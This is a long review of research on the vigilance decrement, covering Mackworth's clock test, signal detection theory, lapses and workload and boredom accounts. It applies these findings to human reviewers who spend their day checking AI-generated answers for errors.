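# Vigilance decrement and cognitive load: how well people keep checking over a working day, and what this means for checking AI output

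## What vigilance, mental workload and fatigue mean, and how checking is measured

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how many rare targets a person detects as they spend longer on one task. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in airport screeners, radiologists and other people who search for something that is usually not there. People who check AI output now do this kind of work too. For example, a reviewer might spend her day reading answers that an AI model has written for a company's customers. Most are sound, but a few contain a wrong figure or an invented rule, and she has to flag those before they go out.

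If someone checking AI output catches fewer errors at six in the evening than at nine in the morning, there are several possible explanations. Her attention may have wandered. She may be reading as closely as before but want more proof before she flags anything. She may be tired or just bored. She may check less because the system is usually right (automation complacency), or follow its recommendation instead of looking for errors herself (automation bias). Some researchers also hold that making many decisions in a row pushes people towards the easy option, which is known as decision fatigue.

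### Vigilance, workload and fatigue

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. For someone checking AI output, this means staying ready to catch a wrong answer after many correct ones. They distinguish vigilance from arousal and alertness, which are a general readiness not directed at anything in particular, so a person can be wide awake without attending to the task. Many writers use "sustained attention" as a synonym for vigilance, but Hemmerich and colleagues would reserve that term for more intense work, such as driving through a city at rush hour, and use "vigilance" for tasks like driving on a long, empty highway. Checking AI answers fits neither example well, because errors are rare but every answer needs careful reading.

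The vigilance decrement is a pattern in results in which people detect fewer targets, or respond more slowly, as time on task increases. If a checker flags eight of the first ten faulty answers in a session and six of the last ten, that is a decrement, whatever its cause.

Mental workload, which many people call cognitive load, is a less settled idea. The survey *Human Mental Workload* contains more than forty definitions. According to the preview from BSI, the British standards body, the international standard on the subject avoids treating the phrase as a technical term because people apply it to both causes and effects. Most definitions treat workload as the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, an idea that *Dual Frequency Head Maps* traces through several authors. Checking a legal summary against three source documents takes up far more of that capacity than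 checking a two-line answer about opening hours, even early in the day after a good night's sleep. Researchers often measure workload by asking people to rate it on scales such as the NASA Task Load Index.

ISO's *Ergonomic principles related to mental work-load* (1991) defines mental fatigue as a temporary impairment that depends on the intensity, duration and pattern over time of the preceding strain. A European Commission road-safety page adds an unwillingness to put in effort. For example, after seven hours of legal summaries, the checker skims an answer that she could still check properly if she had to.

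ISO classes reduced vigilance as a "fatigue-like state" rather than as fatigue, along with monotony and mental satiation (an irritated rejection of a repetitive task). These states arise from situations with little variety and pass quickly once the task or surroundings change, whereas fatigue needs recuperation. The 2017 edition of the standard keeps this distinction, as the European Union Agency for Railways shows in its glossary entry *Fatigue-like states*. A rough test is to give the checker a different job for twenty minutes. If her checking recovers, she lacked variety, and if it doesn't, she probably needs rest. Asking her whether she feels tired won't distinguish the two, because people feel tired in both conditions.

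### Four clocks

"Later in the day" can refer to minutes on task without a break, hours worked, hours awake or the time of day. Two people checking at five in the afternoon can differ on the first three. Suppose one woke at six, started work at nine and came back from a break ten minutes ago, so she has been on task for ten minutes, at work for eight hours and awake for eleven. The other woke at noon, started at four and has not taken a break, so he has been on task and at work for one hour and awake for five.

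Time on task, hours awake and time of day need to be distinguished because their remedies differ. A break resets time on task, but only sleep resets hours awake. Nothing resets the time of day, which affects people through the circadian rhythm, defined by the British rail regulator ORR as the internal 24-hour clock that controls alertness and sleepiness. Safety bodies also separate these causes. CIRAS, a British safety-reporting service for transport workers, summarises the regulator's account of fatigue as weariness from working too long, working against the body clock, heavy workload, or too little good rest or sleep. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists poor sleep and extended duty as separate sources of fatigue.

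On an ordinary day shift, all of these quantities tend to rise together. If a study finds worse checking in the afternoon than in the morning, we therefore can't tell which of them caused the decline unless the schedule separates them, for example through staggered starts. A half-hour laboratory session tests the effect of minutes on task, and its results don't necessarily apply to the eighth hour of a shift.

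### Signal detection theory

The share of errors caught is not enough to show that checking has got worse. In the early 1960s, researchers began to use signal detection theory instead. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) set out the theory for vigilance research in *Beyond detection rate*.

The theory treats evidence as a matter of degree, so every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the checker. Sound answers usually arouse little and faulty ones more, but a sound answer on an unfamiliar subject may arouse a good deal, and a fluent faulty one hardly any. Plotting how often each amount of suspicion occurs, separately for sound and faulty answers, gives two bell-shaped curves. Because the curves overlap, no rule can sort the answers perfectly, and the checker has to pick a cut-off and flag every answer above it. Flagging a faulty answer is a hit, and failing to flag one is a miss. Flagging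 a sound answer is a false alarm, and leaving one unflagged is a correct rejection.

Let H be the share of faulty answers that she flags and F the share of sound answers that she flags. Two numbers then describe her performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the area under the curve lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645.

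The formulas follow from the two curves. The sound answers have a mean of 0 and the faulty ones a mean of d′, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is k. A share F of the sound answers lies above k, so k = −z(F). A share H of the faulty answers lies above k, so d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). This distance between the means is called sensitivity, and it measures how well she can tell faulty answers from sound ones. The response criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the means, so c = k − d′/2, which equals −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. When c is 0 she favours neither verdict, and the higher c is, the more evidence she needs before she calls an answer faulty.

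A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, while better sensitivity can raise hits and lower false alarms. Even specialists confused the two at first. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe a participant at a 1961 symposium who reported that practice had increased correct detections and reduced false ones. He supposed that the observers had become stricter. Donald Broadbent disagreed and drew the two curves moving apart on the blackboard.

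### One fall in the hit rate, three causes

Suppose the checker reviews 1,000 answers in the mornings over several weeks, 100 of them faulty. She flags 80 of the faulty answers and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, which gives a d′ of about 2.49 and a c of about 0.40. In the evenings she checks another 1,000 answers with the same mix, but flags only 67 of the faulty ones. At least three different changes could explain the drop.

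| | Faulty answers flagged (of 100) | Sound answers flagged (of 900) | d′ from the totals | c from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 80 | 45 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Evening, stricter criterion | 67 | 18 | 2.49 | 0.81 |
| Evening, lower sensitivity | 67 | 45 | 2.08 | 0.60 |
| Evening, lapses on 16% of answers | 67 | 38 | 2.17 | 0.64 |

With a stricter criterion, she can tell good from bad as well as before but doesn't flag doubtful cases. Her false alarm rate drops to 2%. Her total errors, misses plus false alarms, fall from 65 to 51, so a manager who tracked only the percentage of correct decisions would see an improvement.

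With lower sensitivity, faulty answers no longer stand out as they did. She still flags 5% of the sound ones, because her cut-off has not moved relative to them. The calculated c goes up all the same, since it counts from the midpoint between the curves and the midpoint has shifted. (Had c itself stayed at 0.40, a fall to 67% hits would have brought false alarms up to about 11%.)

A lapse is a moment when she is not attending to the answer at all. Suppose she passes 16% of the answers unread and treats the rest as she did in the morning. Her hit rate falls from 80% to 67% (84% of 80%), and her false-alarm rate from 5% to 4.2% (84% of 5%). Judging by these rates, her sensitivity seems to have dropped and her criterion to have tightened, although neither has changed for the answers she read. Klein and Feltmate warn that a stretch without responses is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion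 combined with a loss of sensitivity.

The hit rate is the same in all three evenings, so an employer who sees only that figure may choose the wrong remedy. Prevalence (the share of items that are targets), instructions and rewards can all shift a criterion, as Skinner and Giesbrecht note, so a checker who has become too strict might need to be told how many errors are really in the stream, or what happens when one is missed. If sensitivity has fallen, the promising changes are to put the source document next to the answer or allow more time for each answer. Neither helps if a lapse means she never read the answer, and the natural things to try then are breaks, shorter stints and a change of task. One remedy may also help with more than one problem. In an 18-minute laboratory task, periodic feedback reduced both the fall in d′ and the shift to a stricter criterion, according to *Periodic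 performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*.

Counting false alarms as well as hits is of limited help in explaining why hits fell. In the example, lower sensitivity gives 45 false alarms and lapses give 38, but a count of that size would vary by six or seven by chance alone. Many checkers also raise far fewer false alarms than this. If the checker began with one false alarm in 900, a stricter criterion could only reduce that to none, so her hits would fall with no visible fall in false alarms, which looks like lost sensitivity.

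Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that tested for this floor effect. Participants watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the non-targets were everyday objects. For another, some of those objects were replaced with animals that don't have four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers pooled all the non-targets, sensitivity seemed to fall over time. When they compared the targets only with the confusable animals, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Other researchers have disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to reject sensitivity losses in every kind of vigil.

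A more basic problem is that two numbers cannot determine four unknowns. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, list these as sensitivity, criterion, the rate of lapses, and the rate at which people guess "yes" during a lapse. One way to separate them is to vary how obvious the targets are and plot the share reported against target strength, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its upper end, because a person who isn't looking misses even obvious targets. If errors were so obvious that their d′ was 4, the checker with the stricter criterion would still flag about 97% of them, while the one with lapses would flag only about 83%.

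Studies that use such curves have weakened the evidence that people lose sensitivity during a task. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found signs of all three changes. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tested 356 people on a task designed to encourage sensitivity losses. They found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, and against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed an earlier study and attributed its apparent sensitivity loss to a badly specified model.

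Those participants judged the distance between small marks on a screen, which is very different from reading prose. The numerical task used by Gyles and colleagues is slightly more similar. For 12 minutes, 180 people judged whether sets of four three-digit readings indicated normal or malicious network activity. Estimated lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, but the hit rate showed no clear fall, partly because people also got better at judging the numbers. A checker's hit rate can therefore stay steady while her attention lapses more often, if her skill improves at the same time.

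All of these methods require somebody to know which items were faulty. Experimenters know because they made the items, but the company in the example does not, since an error that its checker missed looks like any other answer until a customer complains. To calculate even a hit rate, the company would have to pay for a second, more careful reading of a sample, or plant known errors among the answers and record which ones the checker catches.

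## Mackworth's clock test and the laboratory vigil

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and wanted to find the submarines, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at the Medical Research Council's applied psychology unit in Cambridge, to study the problem. The unit's *Progress Report* (1946) notes that most of its wartime research existed only as unpublished reports. Mackworth published his experiments on watchkeeping in 1948, and in a longer monograph in 1950.

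### The clock and the two-hour watch

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, a plain white surface with a six-inch pointer that moved round it in equal jumps, one every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, at most about 1% of the jumps were double jumps. In the basic experiment, each person watched alone for two hours.

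Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly until the end of the test, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, likewise describes detection in the first half-hour as considerably better than in any other. Mackworth found the same pattern with a simulated radar screen and a task in which people listened for an occasional longer tone. RAF records of real submarine detections showed a similar drop early in the operator's watch. Broadbent concluded that the effect was not peculiar to the clock test or the laboratory.

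### What restored detection

Rest restored detection completely. When two people took turns watching for half an hour each, detection stayed roughly constant over the two hours. It also held up for the full session when a loudspeaker told the watcher after every signal whether he had caught or missed it.

In another version, the experimenter telephoned after an hour and asked the watcher to do even better. Detection returned to its starting level, but the benefit wore off within about half an hour. Shalev reports that having to wait for a call also lowered performance overall.

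Asking people in advance to take extra care did not improve their detection. Mackworth gave some people a second display on which an aircraft would enter a "danger zone" after an hour, and told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point. Their detection declined just as it did in people without the briefing. The telephone call was also a request to try harder, so we can't conclude that such requests are useless. But the call also interrupted the watch midway, so we can't separate the effect of the request from that of the interruption.

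Benzedrine, an amphetamine, kept detection steady for the two hours, while dummy tablets had no effect. Mackworth and a colleague also tested drugs of this group for all three armed services, according to the MRC Applied Psychology Unit. The experimenter's presence also affected performance. A later researcher, Fraser, failed to find the usual decline on the clock test and wondered whether this was because he had stayed in the room. He then used a different visual task to compare people's performance with and without him in the room, and they did much better when he was there.

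For an employer whose staff check AI output, breaks are the easiest of these measures to copy. The employer could give feedback after every signal only if the signals were errors it had planted.

### Vigils without a decline

Even in the laboratory, detection doesn't always fall, and whether it does depends partly on how long the signal lasts. Broadbent describes an experiment in which Fraser showed people a series of circles and asked them to report any of unusual size. Detection declined over the session when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. In Broadbent's own experiment, people watched twenty dials, and a dangerous reading stayed in place until they acted on it. They were no slower to respond at the end than at the beginning. Adams, however, found no reliable effect of signal duration on the decline, although he compared separate groups,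 which makes a modest effect hard to detect.

An AI answer also stays on the screen until the checker has finished with it. This ought to help her, but less than it helped people watching dials, who could catch a dangerous reading they had missed the next time they looked. Once she approves an answer, any wrong figure in it disappears from view.

Having to respond to everything doesn't seem to help. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews gave some people one key for the double jumps and another for the ordinary ones, so they pressed a key every second, but their detection still declined. A checker who has to click "approve" or "reject" on each answer is in a similar position, and clicking alone doesn't guarantee that she keeps reading.

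The rule for recognising a target also affects how much performance declines. When people listened to one digit per second, their performance declined little if the target was three identical digits in a row, but it did decline if the target was an odd digit, then an even one, then another odd one. Broadbent groups this result with several others in which harder targets led to steeper declines. In the clock test, people who made few mistakes at the start also declined little, while those who made many got worse.

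Detection can stay steady throughout a session and still be poor. In Elliott's listening experiments, people didn't get worse during a session, but the sounds had to be far louder throughout than they would for someone expecting one. Adams and his colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, but people missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* contrasts these results with Jerison's experiment, in which people watched three displays at once and detection began to fall from the first signal. The chapter doesn't resolve the conflict.

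Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to make the detection rates from 37 studies comparable and called the decline "more presumed than established". None of the studies met his original criteria. Participants had little practice, and experimenters rarely measured how well participants could detect the signal before the vigil began. Many experimenters also averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the part of the curve where detection changed fastest. With these reservations, he found that the loss for stationary signals was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals led to larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. In a later review, he found that at least half of the final loss came in the first 15 minutes.

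In the typical vigil, detection drops early and then levels off, and in Mackworth's experiment half an hour's rest reversed the loss. On this evidence, a checker who took proper breaks would go through the same short decline several times a day rather than get steadily worse all day. If she did worse at five in the afternoon than at ten in the morning after an equally long stint, something else, such as accumulated fatigue, would have to be the cause.

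### A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity

Mackworth counted only the signals that people reported, so his results can't show whether their sensitivity (d′) fell or their criterion for reporting a signal became stricter. Researchers have disagreed for more than sixty years about which of these happens, and Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute through the published experiments.

Before the 1960s, researchers tended to treat false alarms as guesses, so they used the false-alarm rate to estimate how many hits were due to luck and subtracted those. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested this idea by asking watchers how confident they were in each report. The answers fit signal detection theory better than guessing, and in 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that time on task made watchers' criterion for reporting a signal stricter. Hits had not declined in their study, however, so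 it couldn't show what causes the usual decline.

In the same year J. F. Mackworth (not Norman Mackworth) and Taylor came to the opposite conclusion. The hand of their clock moved steadily, and the signal was a brief pause. They found that d′ fell as the watch went on, even when people had to choose between set alternatives, which meant that reluctance to report a signal could not explain the fall.

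Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and people said whether each flash was a brighter one and whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory found no sign of a fall in d′ and suggested that J. F. Mackworth and Taylor's task was different because it required difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate doubt this because d′ had fallen in both easy and hard versions of the pausing clock, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were of intermediate difficulty. They suggest that the pace of responding explains the difference instead. Watchers of the pausing clock responded about every five seconds, while those in Broadbent and Gregory's first study averaged about one response a minute or fewer. This explanation fits a later experiment by J. F. Mackworth, who used brighter flashes as signals and found that d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when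 they came slowly.

Most of the evidence from these years favoured a stricter criterion as the explanation. In a 1970 review, Swets and Kristofferson listed more than ten studies in which d′ stayed level. Swets added about thirty more in 1977 and found that the criterion consistently became stricter over time. Significant drops in d′ were unusual and amounted to about 20%. In an experiment particularly relevant to checking for rare errors, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and varied how often one disc was slightly too large, from 2% to 36% of rows. Sensitivity held steady over time, but the criterion became stricter, especially when targets were rare. One proposed reason is that people expect too many targets at first and lower their expectations as they go.

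### Parasuraman's experiment

Parasuraman and Davies suspected that the studies disagreed because the tasks made different demands. They sorted earlier vigils by the sense involved, the number of sources, the event rate and the kind of comparison required. A "simultaneous" task presents everything needed for the judgement at once, while a "successive" task requires people to compare what they see or hear with a standard they remember. Checking an answer about refunds is simultaneous if the refund policy is open beside it, and successive if the checker relies on her memory of the policy. Sensitivity had fallen only in successive tasks with a high event rate (one event every 2.5 seconds or faster, according to Swets), and not in all of those.

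In 1979 Parasuraman tested this pattern directly, in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. Four groups listened to sounds for three blocks of 15 minutes. In the simultaneous task each event was a short burst of noise, and the target was a burst with a tone inside it. In the successive task each event was a tone, and the target was a slightly louder tone, which people could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, with about one target a minute at the slower rate and two at the faster, so targets made up the same share of events in every group. After each sound, people rated their confidence on a four-point scale, and Parasuraman calculated d′ from these ratings.

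Hits and false alarms both fell over time in all four groups, as they do when people become stricter about what they report as a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that compared loudness from memory at 30 sounds a minute.

The two tasks also differed in that only the simultaneous one involved finding a sound in noise, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with a pair of flashing lights. One group had to notice when both lights were slightly dimmer than usual, which required memory. Another looked for one light that was dimmer than the other, and a third looked for a small circle inside one of the lights. Hits fell in all three groups, but d′ fell only in the group that had to remember the usual brightness.

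Someone checking AI answers reads a few a minute at most, far below the rate at which Parasuraman found a decline in the ability to detect targets. If his results carry over to reading, her ability to recognise a faulty answer should not decline during the session. She would still become less willing to flag doubtful answers, because his participants adopted a stricter criterion at both rates and with both kinds of comparison.

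### The 1995 meta-analysis

By the 1990s, enough new experiments had been done to check Parasuraman's rule against a larger set. See and colleagues (1995) collected 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition where they could, they took the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the vigil and divided it by the square root of the mean square error for the effect of time. A positive result means that sensitivity fell, as it did in the great majority of conditions. The mean effect was 0.71.

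The effect of 0.71 is hard to translate into missed targets. When researchers measure the same people at the start and at the end, the error term normally leaves out stable differences between them. The effect may therefore look larger than it would on the scale used to compare separate groups.

See and colleagues also divided the tasks into "sensory" ones, which involve a physical change such as a brighter flash, and "cognitive" ones, which involve symbols. In one cognitive task, people watch a series of blurred digits and report each zero. Klein and Feltmate reproduce See and colleagues' results by type of task, shown below with the number of conditions in brackets.

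| Type of task | Mean fall in sensitivity (effect size), low event rate | Mean fall in sensitivity (effect size), high event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7 conditions) | 0.74 (30 conditions) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1 condition) | 0.47 (30 conditions) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15 conditions) | 0.72 (45 conditions) |
| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3 conditions) | 0.76 (5 conditions) |

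The table covers 136 conditions rather than 138, and its average, weighted by the number of conditions, is about 0.64 rather than 0.71. The exact values therefore need some caution, but they clearly don't fit Parasuraman's rule. Sensitivity fell in simultaneous tasks too, and the largest average loss was in simultaneous tasks at a low event rate, where he would have predicted none. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity were much more common than researchers had believed.

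Event rate still mattered, but its effect depended on the kind of task. In a regression across the conditions, a faster rate went with a much larger predicted loss for two kinds of task. The predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest for successive comparisons of sensory material, and from near zero to about 0.5 for simultaneous comparisons of symbols. For the other two kinds of task, faster events went with slightly smaller losses.

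The table has very little data on slow, symbolic work such as reading AI answers. Checking an answer against an open document corresponds most closely to a cell with a single condition, which had no loss. Checking it against a remembered rule corresponds to a cell with three conditions and an average loss of 0.78. This is a reason to keep the source document in view, but four conditions are far too few to be conclusive.

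### When there are almost no false alarms

In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that many of these losses of sensitivity were not real. They pointed out that modern vigilance tasks are often so short or so easy that people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If people then adopt a stricter criterion, hits can fall but false alarms have almost no room to, so d′, the measure of sensitivity, can drop even when sensitivity hasn't changed.

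Suppose a watcher has a true d′ of 4 throughout a session, and sees 20 targets and 200 non-targets in both the first and last parts. She reports 16 targets in the first part but only 12 in the last, because her criterion has become stricter. The expected number of false alarms is about 0.16 in the first part and 0.02 in the last, so the researcher will usually count none in either. The formula for d′ can't use a false-alarm rate of zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common solution is to add 0.5 to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, which makes the false-alarm rate 0.5 out of 201 in both parts. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.60 to 3.05, although her ability to recognise a target hasn't changed.

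The severity of the distortion depends on the numbers involved and the measure used. In simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles, a measure that used the half-response correction performed well when false alarms were scarce, but A′, a popular alternative to d′, did not. A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed the same. This casts doubt on several published losses of sensitivity, including a drop from about 0.905 to 0.886 reported by Klein and Feltmate's own laboratory.

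Thomson and colleagues supported their argument with the experiment on four-legged animals described earlier. Its lures, animals without four legs, were as frequent as its targets, which gave participants a chance to make false alarms. The result shows that a stricter criterion can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, but not that this happened in every earlier study.

Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural problems. Klein and Feltmate agree that it leaves out much of the older literature, and some of those older results are hard to explain by a shortage of false alarms. J. F. Mackworth and Taylor's watchers raised many false alarms in most conditions. In Parasuraman's experiment with sounds, false alarms fell in all four groups, so they can't have been at zero when the session began. Sensitivity fell in only one of those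 groups, which would also be strange if scarce false alarms had caused the loss.

Teichner had gone further in 1972. He thought the scarcity of false alarms made signal detection theory unsuitable for vigilance data, and he left its measures out of his analysis. He also objected that the theory assumes observers know how likely a signal is, which people in a short experiment have little chance to learn.

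### Lapses

Jerison and Pickett proposed another explanation in 1963, early in the dispute over sensitivity. They suggested that watchers repeatedly decide whether to attend to the display, so hits could fall simply because their attention lapsed more often.

Lapses can also explain results that a shortage of false alarms can't. When a task forces people to choose between alternatives, a person who wasn't attending has to guess, and those guesses lower the measured d′. Lapses could therefore have caused the fall in d′ that J. F. Mackworth and Taylor found. The same might be true of Parasuraman's fast successive group, but only if people lapsed more in that task than in the other three.

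Psychometric curves made it possible to test for this. McCarley and Yamani's 2021 study had used them and found all three changes together. In response, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez applied the same method to data from Luna and colleagues' large comparison of laboratory and online testing, in which people had to notice when an arrow in the middle of the screen was slightly higher or lower than usual. The original analysis had found a highly significant fall in sensitivity, but with the curves they found evidence for lapses instead. The later experiment by McCarley, Gyles and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

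### What researchers agree on

Few researchers now dispute that the criterion usually becomes stricter during a vigil. Broadbent and Gregory, Parasuraman, Thomson and McCarley all found this, using very different tasks and methods. Evidence that lapses contribute to the decrement is newer but growing. It is still unclear whether sensitivity also falls, and in which tasks. Klein and Feltmate want researchers to repeat the work of Parasuraman and of See and colleagues, again sorting tasks by type, but with methods that stay accurate when participants lapse or make no false alarms.

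Researchers have also not agreed on how to design such experiments. Jerison recalled the psychologist Don Norman advising him to change the vigil so that people would raise more false alarms, which would make sensitivity measurable. Jerison was reluctant because watchers normally raise very few, and he feared that a task designed to provoke more would no longer be the one radar operators had failed at. His objection may matter less for AI output, because ordinary work already includes something like Thomson's lures. A correct answer can look wrong to a checker who doesn't know the subject.

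## Why detection falls: experiments on workload, boredom and rest

During a vigil, people become stricter about what they report and let more items pass unattended. When a checker reads an answer properly at 9:05 and passes a similar one unread at 9:35, either careful reading has become harder for her or it seems less worth the trouble. Researchers disagree about which, and the practical advice depends on the answer. If she has used up some mental resource, her employer should make the work easier, but if she is bored, easier work could make her check less well.

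### Depletion of a limited resource

The most popular explanation for the fall in detection is that watching is hard work. Each item uses some of a limited supply of mental capacity, and a continuous task leaves no time for the supply to recover, so less is left for later items. If this is right, increasing the mental workload should make detection fall faster.

Researchers have tested this by giving people something to hold in working memory, the short-term store we use to remember a phone number while dialling. In *Working memory load and the vigilance decrement*, Helton and Russell (2011) had 745 people look for targets in a stream of characters. Some also did a verbal or spatial memory task, while others did matching tasks with nothing to remember. With a memory load, people's responses slowed more over time and their sensitivity dropped more. Both verbal and spatial loads had this effect,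 so Helton and Russell concluded that both kinds of memory use the same "executive" capacity as vigilance, meaning the processes that direct attention and keep a goal in mind.

An earlier experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman had suggested that the kind of load matters. Twelve young adults watched for 20 minutes for a black oval that sometimes flashed further from the centre of the screen than usual. Meanwhile, they compared each picture in a series of wrenches with the one two steps back, judging location in one session and colour in the other. Sensitivity to the ovals fell when people had to remember locations, but not colours. General difficulty can't explain this, because people made more mistakes with the colours. It looks as if judging where an oval is and remembering where a wrench was use the same limited capacity, while remembering a colour uses a different one.

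This result came from only twelve participants, so it needed a larger test. Helton and Russell later gave 304 people a similar vigil with ovals. Both verbal and spatial loads reduced sensitivity overall, but the decline over time was steeper for people doing the spatial memory task. It was steeper even when they used spatial memory only between stretches of watching, so the extra decline can't have come from holding locations in mind during the vigil.

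Other results don't fit. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which memory load made no difference to the decline, even when both tasks used the same sense. They cite another in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes an experiment by Desmond and colleagues with pairs of digits. Detection fell more steeply when people could compare the two digits on the screen than when they had to remember the usual size.

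Helton and Russell also measured sensitivity with A′, which can fall because of a change in how readily people report a target. The extra load may therefore have made people more reluctant to respond rather than less able to see the target.

On balance, having to remember things while watching usually steepens the decline in detection, and the risk is greatest when both tasks involve the same kind of information. Checking AI answers is verbal work, so remembering a list of exceptions probably interferes with it more than remembering where a button is.

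### Why a dull task feels demanding

Participants in vigilance experiments rated their workload as high when researchers began to measure it with the NASA Task Load Index. Until then, psychologists had regarded vigilance tasks as undemanding, or "tedious but benign" (Grier and colleagues, 2003).

The index covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Only some of these depend on how much is happening. Suppose a checker has just read 60 correct answers in a row. Nothing difficult has happened, but she had to compare each answer with the policy because it might have been wrong, and she had to keep bringing her attention back to the screen. She can truthfully report high effort and frustration after an hour in which she flagged nothing.

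Grier and colleagues also report that absent-minded people did as well as others on vigilance tasks but rated them as harder. If people missed targets only because they drifted into a mindless state, those most prone to drifting should have missed more. One explanation is that the absent-minded people noticed themselves drifting and worked harder to make up for it.

People may rate vigilance tasks as demanding because the tasks deplete their mental resources, or because the tasks are dull and there are more attractive things to do. *Models of sustained attention* (Esterman and Rothlein, 2019) describes the second explanation as the opportunity-cost model. Workload ratings alone can't distinguish between the two.

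### Boredom and mind wandering

According to underload theories, detection falls because so little happens that people get bored, stop engaging with each item and think about something else. If so, making the task more varied or engaging should help, and people should report more wandering thoughts as their performance falls.

Evidence supports both predictions. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several studies in which people performed better when the task was more engaging or the targets more varied. Esterman and Rothlein note that easier tasks sometimes lead to larger declines in performance, which is hard to explain if the declines happen because the task is too demanding.

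*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) followed both changes in the same 310 students. In a ten-minute online task, the students saw one digit after another and had to press the space bar for every digit except 3, which appeared on about 5% of trials. This is the reverse of Mackworth's test, where people pressed only for a target, but it resembles approving AI answers one after another and having to stop at a bad one. The task paused 15 times so that students could report where their attention had been.

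Accuracy fell from about 0.82 in the first third of the task to 0.77 in the last third, measured by A′, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mind wandering rose from 1.44 to 1.82 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Students whose mind wandering rose faster tended to lose accuracy faster, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two rates of change.

The average student was still mostly on task at the end, so accuracy fell with only a fairly small drift in attention. A correlation also can't show which change caused the other. Mind wandering might lower a student's accuracy, or her mind might start to wander because she has given up on doing well. Motivated and interested students had a smaller increase in mind wandering, but their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's, which also counts against a simple causal explanation.

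Making the task harder may not keep people's minds on it either. Esterman and Rothlein describe evidence that during harder tasks, people's minds wander less often on purpose but more often unintentionally, though they note that not all studies agree. Someone checking a difficult legal summary may not want to daydream and still reach the end without taking it in.

Some researchers think that underload and overload both happen. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under low and high loads but not under an intermediate one. This would explain many of the conflicting results, but the finding hasn't always replicated. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* also suggests that the decline has different causes at different loads, since passing a weak electrical current through the scalp reduced it only when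 the task was demanding.

### Weakening control and withheld effort

Thomson and colleagues argued that neither boredom nor depletion could explain all the findings, so they combined parts of both in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. They assumed that the total amount of attention stays constant and that people's minds wander by default. In their account, keeping attention on the task takes executive control, which weakens with time on task, so more and more attention goes to wandering thoughts.

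Suppose a checker has 100 units of attention, and careful checking takes 60. At nine o'clock she gives 80 to the answers and 20 to her plans for the weekend. By half past nine she gives 50 to each and has begun to miss errors, although she still has all 100 units. If she also had to remember a list of exceptions, careful checking might take 75, and she would start missing errors sooner. The theory can explain why people's checking declines faster when they also have to remember things, without assuming that attention runs out.

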